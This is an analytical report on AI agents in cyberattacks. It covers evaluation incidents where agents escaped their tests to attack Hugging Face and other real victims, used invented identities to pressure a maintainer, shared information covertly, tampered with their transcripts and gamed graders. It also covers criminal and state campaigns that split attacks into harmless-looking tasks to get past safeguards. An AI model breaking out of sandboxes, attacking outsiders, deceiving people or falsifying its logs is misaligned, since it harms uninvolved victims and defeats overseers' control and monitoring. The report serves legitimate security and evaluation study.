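Skilled people without AI are also becoming a less useful comparison. At a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents, according to Pogorelec. The agents may not explain those teams' success, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. But if skilled attackers are also using agents, a test of what a new model adds should use an expert who already has last year's model as the baseline.

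## Tests in which agents reached real systems

Lin and colleagues tested agents on a working network with the owner's consent and a researcher watching each agent. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed cases with neither safeguard. Their agents had acted against outsiders' computers, and in one case against people, during tests in which they were asked only to attack practice targets. Nobody planned these cases as measurements, but they show what agents did on networks that no evaluator had prepared.

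### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work.

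OpenAI meant to prevent the agents from accessing the internet or contacting one another, but some did both. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

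Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over about four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July. The agents were inside its systems for about two and a half of those days. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one server to having administrative access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours.

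Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and said it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The attack had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

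OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in another ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had also taken administrative control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. But the leaders of that response didn't realise that agents were using the service to communicate. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, after a further alert on 19 July.

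Hugging Face's defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because something outside the evaluation shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the following day. The incident therefore doesn't show how much further the attack would have gone, or whether the defenders could have stopped it at its height.

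### An attack for an answer the agents already had

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues (two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how they would be graded. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

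OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader and checked only the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not raise the agents' scores. They could have submitted the flags they had worked out days earlier.

The agents were very good at breaking in but often couldn't tell whether they needed to. Controlled experiments had suggested a similar gap between skill and judgment, but on much smaller tasks. A criminal could probably narrow the gap with little effort, since a person who checked in once a day could have told the agents that they already had what they wanted.

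The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made errors that the investigators sometimes caught late. OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in. The evidence about what the investigated agents reached comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose accounts agree on the main points.

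### An attempt to persuade a maintainer

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models without the developers' filters. The agents had open internet access, which was then standard in AISI's cyber tests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

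In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm.

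Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to conclude that the range had no solution within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain why agents went outside the test, because they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The cyber ranges described earlier contain no people to deceive, so this is rare evidence about social engineering, which real intruders often use. The agent chose whom to approach and kept adapting its story without anyone telling it to. Its attempts failed, but there were too few to show much about how often such an approach would work. AISI thinks that several nearly succeeded and that human vigilance stopped them. An attacker who sent similar code to 200 projects would need only one careless maintainer to accept it.

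### A simulation with a live connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs. The company found three incidents at first and a fourth in August. They involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

All seven were capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. The prompts described a simulation without internet access and didn't say which systems the agent could attack. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach real systems.

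In one challenge, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to several hundred rows of its production data. In another challenge, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, before the registry's security removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

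In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them. An evaluator who looked only at the assigned machine would have recorded a failure.

The agents mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents are weaker evidence of technical skill than the attack on Hugging Face is. They are more informative about the victims' defences. When Anthropic published its first account, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how common this is, but their cases fit warnings from Britain's NCSC about weak defences.

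Anthropic at first said its models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of the simulation, but it later withdrew much of that explanation. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

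The internal research model had seemed more restrained because it stopped after identifying its victim as real. But when the researchers also restarted that run, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so a single run can be misleading about an agent's restraint as well as its skill.

Anthropic had not seen signs of behaviour this serious in its tests before release. It has since built a replica of the Mythos 5 incident. In the replica, Mythos 5 takes a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures measure willingness, so the lower rate doesn't mean the newer models are less able to attack.

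### How cheating makes a score invalid

ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether an agent can turn a given flaw into a working exploit. But an agent can also pass without exploiting anything, by calculating the flag from the benchmark's public code. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could have got a perfect score this way.

Some earlier passes may be doubtful too. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets, or 269 to 359 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. But OpenAI found only 198 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly. If both figures are right, its models produced correct flags for at least 71 tasks that can't be solved as intended, and perhaps 161 or more, either by using some other flaw or by cheating. The estimate may be too high, but someone should check before treating older scores as measures of exploit development.

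Impossible tasks also encourage cheating. The 198 unanswered tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even the most skilled agent loses marks on such tasks if it is honest, which gives agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

Once evaluators detect cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40.

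| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them as failures | 40% |

None of these is necessarily the agent's true ability, because nobody knows how many of the 20 it could have solved honestly. It may have cheated because it was stuck, or because cheating was quicker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent appeared to pass half of such tasks but cheated in 16% of those passes, it would have passed only 42% of the tasks honestly.

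The same run can produce a score that is far too low as a measure of danger. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents leading the attack on Hugging Face probably never got to submit an answer. An automatic grader would give them the same zero as an agent that couldn't write an exploit. Correcting the score for cheating wouldn't help, because the benchmark didn't measure the break-in. Evaluators would have to assess it separately, as Lin and colleagues did with findings on the university network.

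### Runs that share information and records that agents can change

Success rates are normally calculated as if each run were separate, but agents at OpenAI shared passwords, tools and partial results. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. At AISI, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI has also confirmed that agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board, according to Gear Live (2026).

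If a run succeeds because of something another agent found, its score overstates what a single agent can do. But an attacker can run hundreds of agents and give them a proper way to communicate. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. A test of isolated agents would therefore underestimate an attacker who uses a large team. Still, the agents duplicated work, ignored one another's requests and sometimes undid one another's changes, so 700 agents were much less than 700 times as productive as one.

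Reading transcripts is the usual way to catch cheating and sharing, but agents interfered with the transcripts too. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, more than 7%, contained false output that agents had inserted. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they can't rule out subtler insertions.

According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of records. Until this is clear, evaluators have good reason to keep a log outside the agent's reach, such as a record of network traffic.

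### How different an outside attacker's position is

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attack shows the most the models could do, not how a commercial product behaves, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened their refusals. The agents also had a lot of computing power and started inside an AI company's network. The table compares their position with an outside attacker's.

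| Condition at OpenAI | Position of an outside attacker |
|---|---|
| Weakened refusals and no filters | Needs a stolen or downloadable model, or a way round the safeguards |
| A start inside a research network | Already has internet access |
| Exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | Could have found the same ones |
| Hundreds of agents, some running for days | Can buy this with enough money |
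| No need to make a profit | Usually has to turn access into money or damage |

The agents' privileged start matters less than it seems to, because it helped them reach the internet, where an outside attacker already begins. They approached Hugging Face as outsiders, using 14 users' credentials that they had found in a public dataset, and needed previously unknown flaws to get from those accounts into the company's own systems. Working from OpenAI's servers was sometimes a disadvantage, because Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots. The break-in is therefore good evidence about agents' ability to gain initial access, which they are given at the start in many cyber ranges.

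The computing is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't published the agents' budgets. It does report that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. If each of the 700 attacking agents used 50 million tokens, at the roughly $2.30 per million that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost on Zero Energy, the attack would have cost about $80,000. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but most governments and successful extortion gangs could afford a sum of that size, while most lone amateurs couldn't.

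The lack of safeguards is a strong objection to using the test to judge what ordinary customers can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. But an attacker who controls the model can leave those out. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon.

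SANS also suggests treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborates it. Hugging Face's logs and the outside investigation have since corroborated much of it. SANS adds that the strongest models solve only about 10–20% of tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym. Even if that figure is still accurate, it isn't very reassuring, because the agent must exploit a specified flaw in each benchmark task, whereas the agents at Hugging Face could look anywhere and needed only a few flaws that worked.

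A more serious limitation is that we hear about these cases because the agents had some success. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody has published a count of the companies they tried and failed to enter. Hugging Face was also an unusual target because it processes files that strangers upload, which gives an attacker an opening they may not have at a bank. The incident proves that agents can break into a working technology company, but we can't infer from it what share of companies they could break into.

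No person chose Hugging Face as a target, planned the attack or approved its steps, so the attack comes closer than any range to the second condition for OpenAI's Critical level, an attack that starts from only a high-level goal. It doesn't match that condition exactly, because the agents had a detailed task, though not one that involved Hugging Face, and hundreds of them worked together. They also had no use for most of what they took. The coordinator with the large budget seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face's systems when it found no link between them and the test, so the attack provides almost no evidence about whether agents could turn that access into a ransom or lasting damage.

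## Reports of attacks that used AI agents

Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, spies and criminals have a use for what they steal, so reports of their attacks are the best evidence of what people gain from using agents in practice. But whoever writes a report sees only part of the attack. An AI company has records of what its model did, a victim has records of what reached its network, and a security company has whatever evidence the attackers failed to hide.

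### An espionage campaign with human checkpoints

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to attack organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and relies mainly on the company's records of what Claude did. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

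Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude studied the targets, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and had to approve the first use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords inside the network, and the final choice of data to take.

These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on the review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. If all of the roughly 30 targets had needed both reviews, people would have spent 3.5 to 15 hours on them in total, so the group would have saved little labour by leaving these decisions to the agent.

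The operators still had to check Claude's findings, because it frequently exaggerated them and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake on the university network when it reported that a failed login had succeeded.

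Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the success rate was about 17%. The victims included large technology companies and government agencies, but Anthropic doesn't estimate the damage. It suspects the group passed its access on to other teams. If so, Claude's records cover only the first part of the operation.

### Doubts about the evidence

Critics complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let other defenders look for the same attack. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that the best incident reports tend to include them. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf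 and that defenders could already detect them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company shares its indicators privately with organisations that have agreements to exchange such information.

Public indicators would help outsiders confirm that the attacks happened, but they wouldn't show how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked more useful questions: how often did people have to intervene, and which tasks did AI really speed up compared with standard tools? Anthropic's report has no count of interventions and no such comparison.

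Klein's account makes the campaign sound less autonomous than the 80–90% figure does. He told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework around Claude, which people did. A person also had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. Klein thinks the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. That fits the top of Anthropic's estimate, because if AI does 90% of the work, one person can do the work of ten. But the estimate covers only tactical work, so it leaves out building the framework. That omission would matter a great deal for a single target, but it matters less across 30, and less still if somebody else can download the framework.

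The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does benefit when people think its models are powerful, but a company that only wanted to advertise would have had little reason to disclose that Claude had made false claims. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner could monitor its use. She suspected the group wanted the attention. If she is right that a state group would normally build its own system, most such attacks would never appear in an AI company's records.

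### More attackers with the same division of labour

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals, political activists and other states' spies had adopted the same way of working. In most cases, agents carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people still chose the victims, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them.

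A French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built an anonymous service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says one person created the whole service.

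A Chinese-speaking group that included two university students targeted about 50 organisations and broke into at least three of them. The group also used agents to search security products for new flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

A Russian-speaking criminal found an attack method that worked and repeated it against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. Repetition like this is much less useful when only one company has what the attacker wants. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

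Anthropic found that more autonomy didn't mean more damage. People directed every step in several of the most serious attacks. The choice of victim could matter more than whether people or AI agents did the work. In one case, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, but the theft was large because the supplier held many other organisations' data.

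None of the cyberattacks Anthropic describes comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic also found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, the most capable it sells. The attackers in these cases therefore used weaker models. A group that stole a stronger model or got around its safeguards could presumably do more.

### An attack with nobody in the loop

On 16 November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what the company's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Their evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the code contained comments in Russian and that the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't name a group or a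 state.

The system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", runs without a person approving any of its steps. It watches for security fixes in widely used software, compares the code before and after each fix, and works out what was wrong. It then writes an exploit and tries it on computers that haven't yet installed the fix.

This attack was autonomous but not very open-ended. The agent can learn from a fix that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and telling GPT-5.5 where to look doubled its success on AgentCyberRange's web applications. The agent can also often check quickly whether an exploit works. The attack therefore resembles a reproduction test repeated on many real computers. Scores on reproduction tests are fairly good evidence about attacks like this one, even if the tests seem artificial.

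People had also made several decisions in advance. Somebody built the system and gave it access to AI models, and *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the operator seemed particularly interested in French websites. Whether this was the first such attack depends on which decisions an agent has to make itself. In September, Anthropic had already described agents that attacked companies' live systems without supervision, though a person had chosen the targets.

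Some of the exploits didn't work, and the agents often left traces that security staff could recognise. Otto describes this as giving up stealth for speed. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

A high failure rate needn't stop an attacker who can test exploits first. If only one in 20 of an agent's exploits works, the agent can try them all on its own copy of the software and use only the working one on the victim. Trying all 20 on the victim would give the victim 19 extra chances to notice the attack.

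Google didn't say how many organisations the attackers broke into. The server held stolen data but also held separate tools for guessing passwords and searching networks, so the data alone doesn't show that every theft happened without human help. The public evidence that a complete attack happened without human help therefore comes mostly from Google's analysis of the server.

### Ready-made frameworks

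Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) advises companies on defending themselves against attackers who use ARTEX and similar scaffolds for automated penetration testing. These scaffolds provide much of what Klein called the hardest part of the 2025 campaign. An attacker who downloads one still has to choose a victim and pay for a model, but no longer needs a team of programmers.

ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw such a tool, since the framework was still easy to get after its removal from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. A control panel isn't an attack, and one person may run several.

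An earlier Google case shows that an attacker may need to add little of their own. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, Google found that attackers are building agents that can troubleshoot their own failures. This is a form of error recovery, but probably an easier one than getting back into a network after being shut out.

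### Five cases in Switzerland

In late November 2026, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the first five attacks in Switzerland that used AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the five, including two that succeeded, targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. None caused a major disruption. The agency hasn't named the victims, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

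Two days before giving these figures, the agency said the agents had got into the victims' systems in every case it knew of. It didn't explain the change, but it may since have learned of an attack that failed.

The agents' success rate can't be inferred from four successes in five reported cases, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company that blocks an attack may not notice it or see a reason to report it. Suppose agents attacked 500 Swiss companies and got into four. If all four victims reported the attack, but only one of the other 496 companies did, the agency would still know of five attacks, four of them successful, even though the true success rate would be 0.8%.

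The agency says such agents often look for known weaknesses that companies haven't fixed, and change methods when defences respond. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC said some AI-assisted attacks had taken internet services offline and others had given intruders a foothold. It blamed familiar mistakes such as publishing passwords along with code.

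A Spanish company had apparently suffered a similar attack by September. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent looked for weaknesses and then accessed the company's files and data. Investigators were still working on the case at the time.

None of these agencies has published a record of what the agents and their operators did at each step. Their statements are good evidence that such attacks succeed against ordinary organisations, but provide little information about how much the people involved had to do.

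### Two weeks of failure at Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity has published more detail about a failed attack. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) draws on the company's account, which includes evidence from another server that attackers had left exposed. The agent ran on CAIRN, a free framework, and worked almost entirely on its own. It was seeking cloud credentials that would let the attacker use two leading AI models. Since the attacker didn't yet have that access, the agent may have been running on a weaker model.

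The agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second. When Perplexity's limits slowed one account, the agent switched to another, using more than 40 in all. When Perplexity blocked one kind of request, the agent tried other ways to disguise it. After two weeks, it still had not gotten into the company's internal services.

The Perplexity agent changed its approach whenever something blocked it, whereas GPT-4 in METR's 2025 paper got stuck repeating one failed action. But many of the Perplexity agent's alternatives were the same request in different disguises. Perplexity checked where each request was really going when it connected, so one defence stopped all of them. Because the tries weren't independent, the formula for repeated tries would have greatly overestimated this agent's chances.

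The volume of requests also revealed the agent. Perplexity's own agent system flagged a wave of new accounts on 2 November, between five and nine days after the attacker created the first ones. The attacker had spread the work across accounts so that no single one showed its full extent. Italy's response team similarly warns that each action by such an agent can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to watch the number and order of requests.

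Related attacks did obtain cloud credentials at two other companies. Perplexity may have been the best defended of the three, so its successful defense does not show that the attacker posed little danger.

### What the attackers supplied

In a test, the evaluator chooses the target, provides the tools and confirms success. In the best-described attacks, people or their software also did much of this. The table leaves out the Swiss cases because too little about them is public. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how the systems worked.

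| Attack | Who chose the target | Tools | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Custom framework, standard tools | An automatic check on exploits, then human review |
| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | People | Custom workflows and a public framework | Automatic retests of access |
| exploit_agent | Partly people, partly software | The operators' own system | Probably whether the exploit worked |
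| Perplexity | Probably people | A public framework | Probably whether a credential worked |

An attacker can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that makes open-ended operations hard. The Perplexity attacker, for example, wanted credentials that could run a particular AI model. A program can test a credential much as it checks a flag in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, so the goal was nearly as clear. A test with a named target and a clear success signal is a reasonable model of such an attack, provided it also includes realistic defences.

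Attackers can automatically test part of an operation's stealth. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious software and, if one did, rewrote the software until it no longer did. The Chinese-speaking group likewise tested exploits on laboratory copies of security products. Such set-ups give an agent the immediate feedback that it normally gets only in a test. But they cover only products that the attacker can obtain, and don't show whether an employee would notice something odd.

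Some criminals leave more to the agent. According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters members often gave it a stolen credential and a general aim, such as retrieving data, and let it work out the rest. They often didn't understand the victim's systems themselves. These tasks were more open-ended than most tests, and they are evidence that agents can choose their own subgoals inside a network. The attacks still don't meet the second condition for OpenAI's Critical level, which is that the agent starts from only a high-level goal, because people provided the initial access and handled the extortion.

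No case in these reports shows an agent choosing a victim, breaking in, and making money from the attack without human help. Most attackers have little reason to automate all three steps, because choosing a victim and demanding a ransom take a person much less time than breaking in would, and a mistake in either could be expensive.

### Weak targets, repetition and recovery

The known results vary too much to combine into one success rate.

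| Campaign | Known targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Switzerland | 5 | 4 |
| Perplexity and related attacks | 3 | 2 |

The activist's rate of 33% is far higher than the 2% chance per target in the earlier example of an attack on 200 companies. But Anthropic selected the campaigns in its report because they were notable, and the activist may have picked targets that looked weak. A typical attacker with the same tools would probably do worse.

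Most of the documented successes seem to have come from weak targets and repetition. Matthews reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues". Anthropic found that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. Some did use new flaws, though even then attackers could rely on repetition. The French-speaking activist, for instance, found one undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it to get into at least four sites.

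The reports give less evidence of agents recovering from setbacks during a difficult intrusion. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. That must have taken many steps, and the agent probably had to correct some mistakes, but the speed suggests that nobody was actively resisting. Perplexity did resist, and its attacker never got in. None of these reports describes an agent that lost access to a well-defended network and then found another way back in.

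It may still happen without being reported. Victims rarely publish detailed logs, and the best public record of agents persisting through thousands of failed actions, the Hugging Face incident, came from a test. The attacks that become public are also unrepresentative. Google and Perplexity both learned a lot from servers that attackers had carelessly left exposed, and Anthropic can observe only people who use Claude. A careful group with a downloadable model and a secured server might appear in none of these reports. The reports probably make attackers who use agents look noisier and more careless than they are, and could easily miss those most able to complete a hard intrusion.

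## What counts of incidents and exploits show

Counts leave out attacks that nobody reports, just as case reports do. They can still show trends, and some include failed attempts, which case reports mostly leave out. But different counts measure different things, such as published incidents, hostile requests and newly discovered flaws, and only some of these depend much on what AI agents can do.

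### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public dataset of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. An attack qualifies if an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has published an account of it. The dataset, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. AI ran 25 of them on its own, ran 67 semi-autonomously and assisted a person in the other 197. The table combines the first two groups as attacks that AI ran at least partly.

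| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran at least part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The rising total could reflect more attacks, more interest in AI among the people who write reports, or both. The rising share is harder to explain by reporting alone. If the real mix of attacks hadn't changed since 2025, the chance of an attack run by AI being reported, relative to one that AI only assisted, would have to have roughly quadrupled in a year. Some increase is likely, because AI-written phishing emails are no longer newsworthy. But Anthropic saw criminals and spies adopt agents over this period, so at least part of the rise in share is probably real.

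The dataset includes attacks other than break-ins. All five entries for 2023 involve cloned voices or faked faces, mostly in fraud, so many of the 197 assisted attacks provide no evidence about an agent's ability to break into a network.

The strength of the evidence also varies. The site grades 146 cases as "confirmed", meaning the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated, with evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts, that attackers used AI. Another 110 are "strong", meaning a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", based on thin or second-hand evidence.

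Only 57 incidents have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 come only from an incident database. The company that runs a model may be the only one with a record of what it did, so having a single publisher isn't always a weakness. In such cases, "confirmed" means that someone in a position to know has said the incident happened, even if no one else has checked.

### Why 25 attacks can precede the first

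On 16 November, Google announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack. A day later, the dataset listed 25 attacks that AI ran on its own. These claims can both be right because Google's is narrower. Otto reports that Google had for the first time identified attackers who automated both the discovery of flaws and their exploitation, with no human in the loop. The dataset's overview describes its autonomy grades only as how much of the attack the AI ran, which leaves open where an attack begins. An agent that uses a published exploit without supervision could therefore count as running an attack on its own but wouldn't meet Google's description.

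A campaign from July shows how much depends on the definition. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an operator who sent an agent a single instruction over a messaging app. The agent decided that its first target, software called Langflow, had too few vulnerable installations. It then compared ten product families by how widely companies used them and how serious their flaws were, and chose a new target. Standard tests leave out this kind of choice, although picking a popular product is easier than picking a company that would be profitable to rob.

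But the agent's attacks failed because the targets required a login, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The same person succeeded with manual attacks and took data. The campaign could therefore be counted as an autonomous operation, but not as an autonomous break-in.

The evidence grades concern whether attackers used AI, not how much it did, so they don't settle such questions. Speed is also an unreliable clue. Security Magazine describes attackers who got from one compromised system to the contents of a database in less than an hour. Either an agent or a skilled person with prepared scripts could do that.

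### What the totals miss

The number of break-ins that become public is the number of attempts, multiplied by the success rate, multiplied by the share of successes that someone reports. Twenty-five public break-ins by AI agents could come from 250 attempts, if 20% succeeded and half of those became public. They could also come from 25,000 attempts, if 1% succeeded and a tenth of those became public. The agents in the first case are 20 times as likely to succeed. Nobody has a count of all attempts by AI agents, so nobody can calculate their success rate from incident reports.

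Failed attacks are the largest gap in the counts because companies have little reason to report attacks they blocked, as in Switzerland. *AI Hacking Incidents* does include some failures, such as attempts to impersonate the heads of Ferrari and LastPass with cloned voices. Successful attackers who stay quiet are also missing. The July campaign became public in such detail only because the agent started a file server that exposed its own files.

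Even when defenders notice an attack, they may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. In May 2026, RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, removed more than 500 malicious packages and suspended new registrations for four days. Researchers linked the packages to OpenAI's agents. The AI Incident Database reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used RubyGems but hadn't verified the claims about malicious uploads. It also reports that RubyGems couldn't confirm that AI had written the packages.

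Publishers also choose which cases to write up, and many of them sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to describe attacks their products caught. Victims often keep quiet for legal reasons. The reports therefore probably overrepresent attacks that vendors' products can detect. MIT, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting biases the data.

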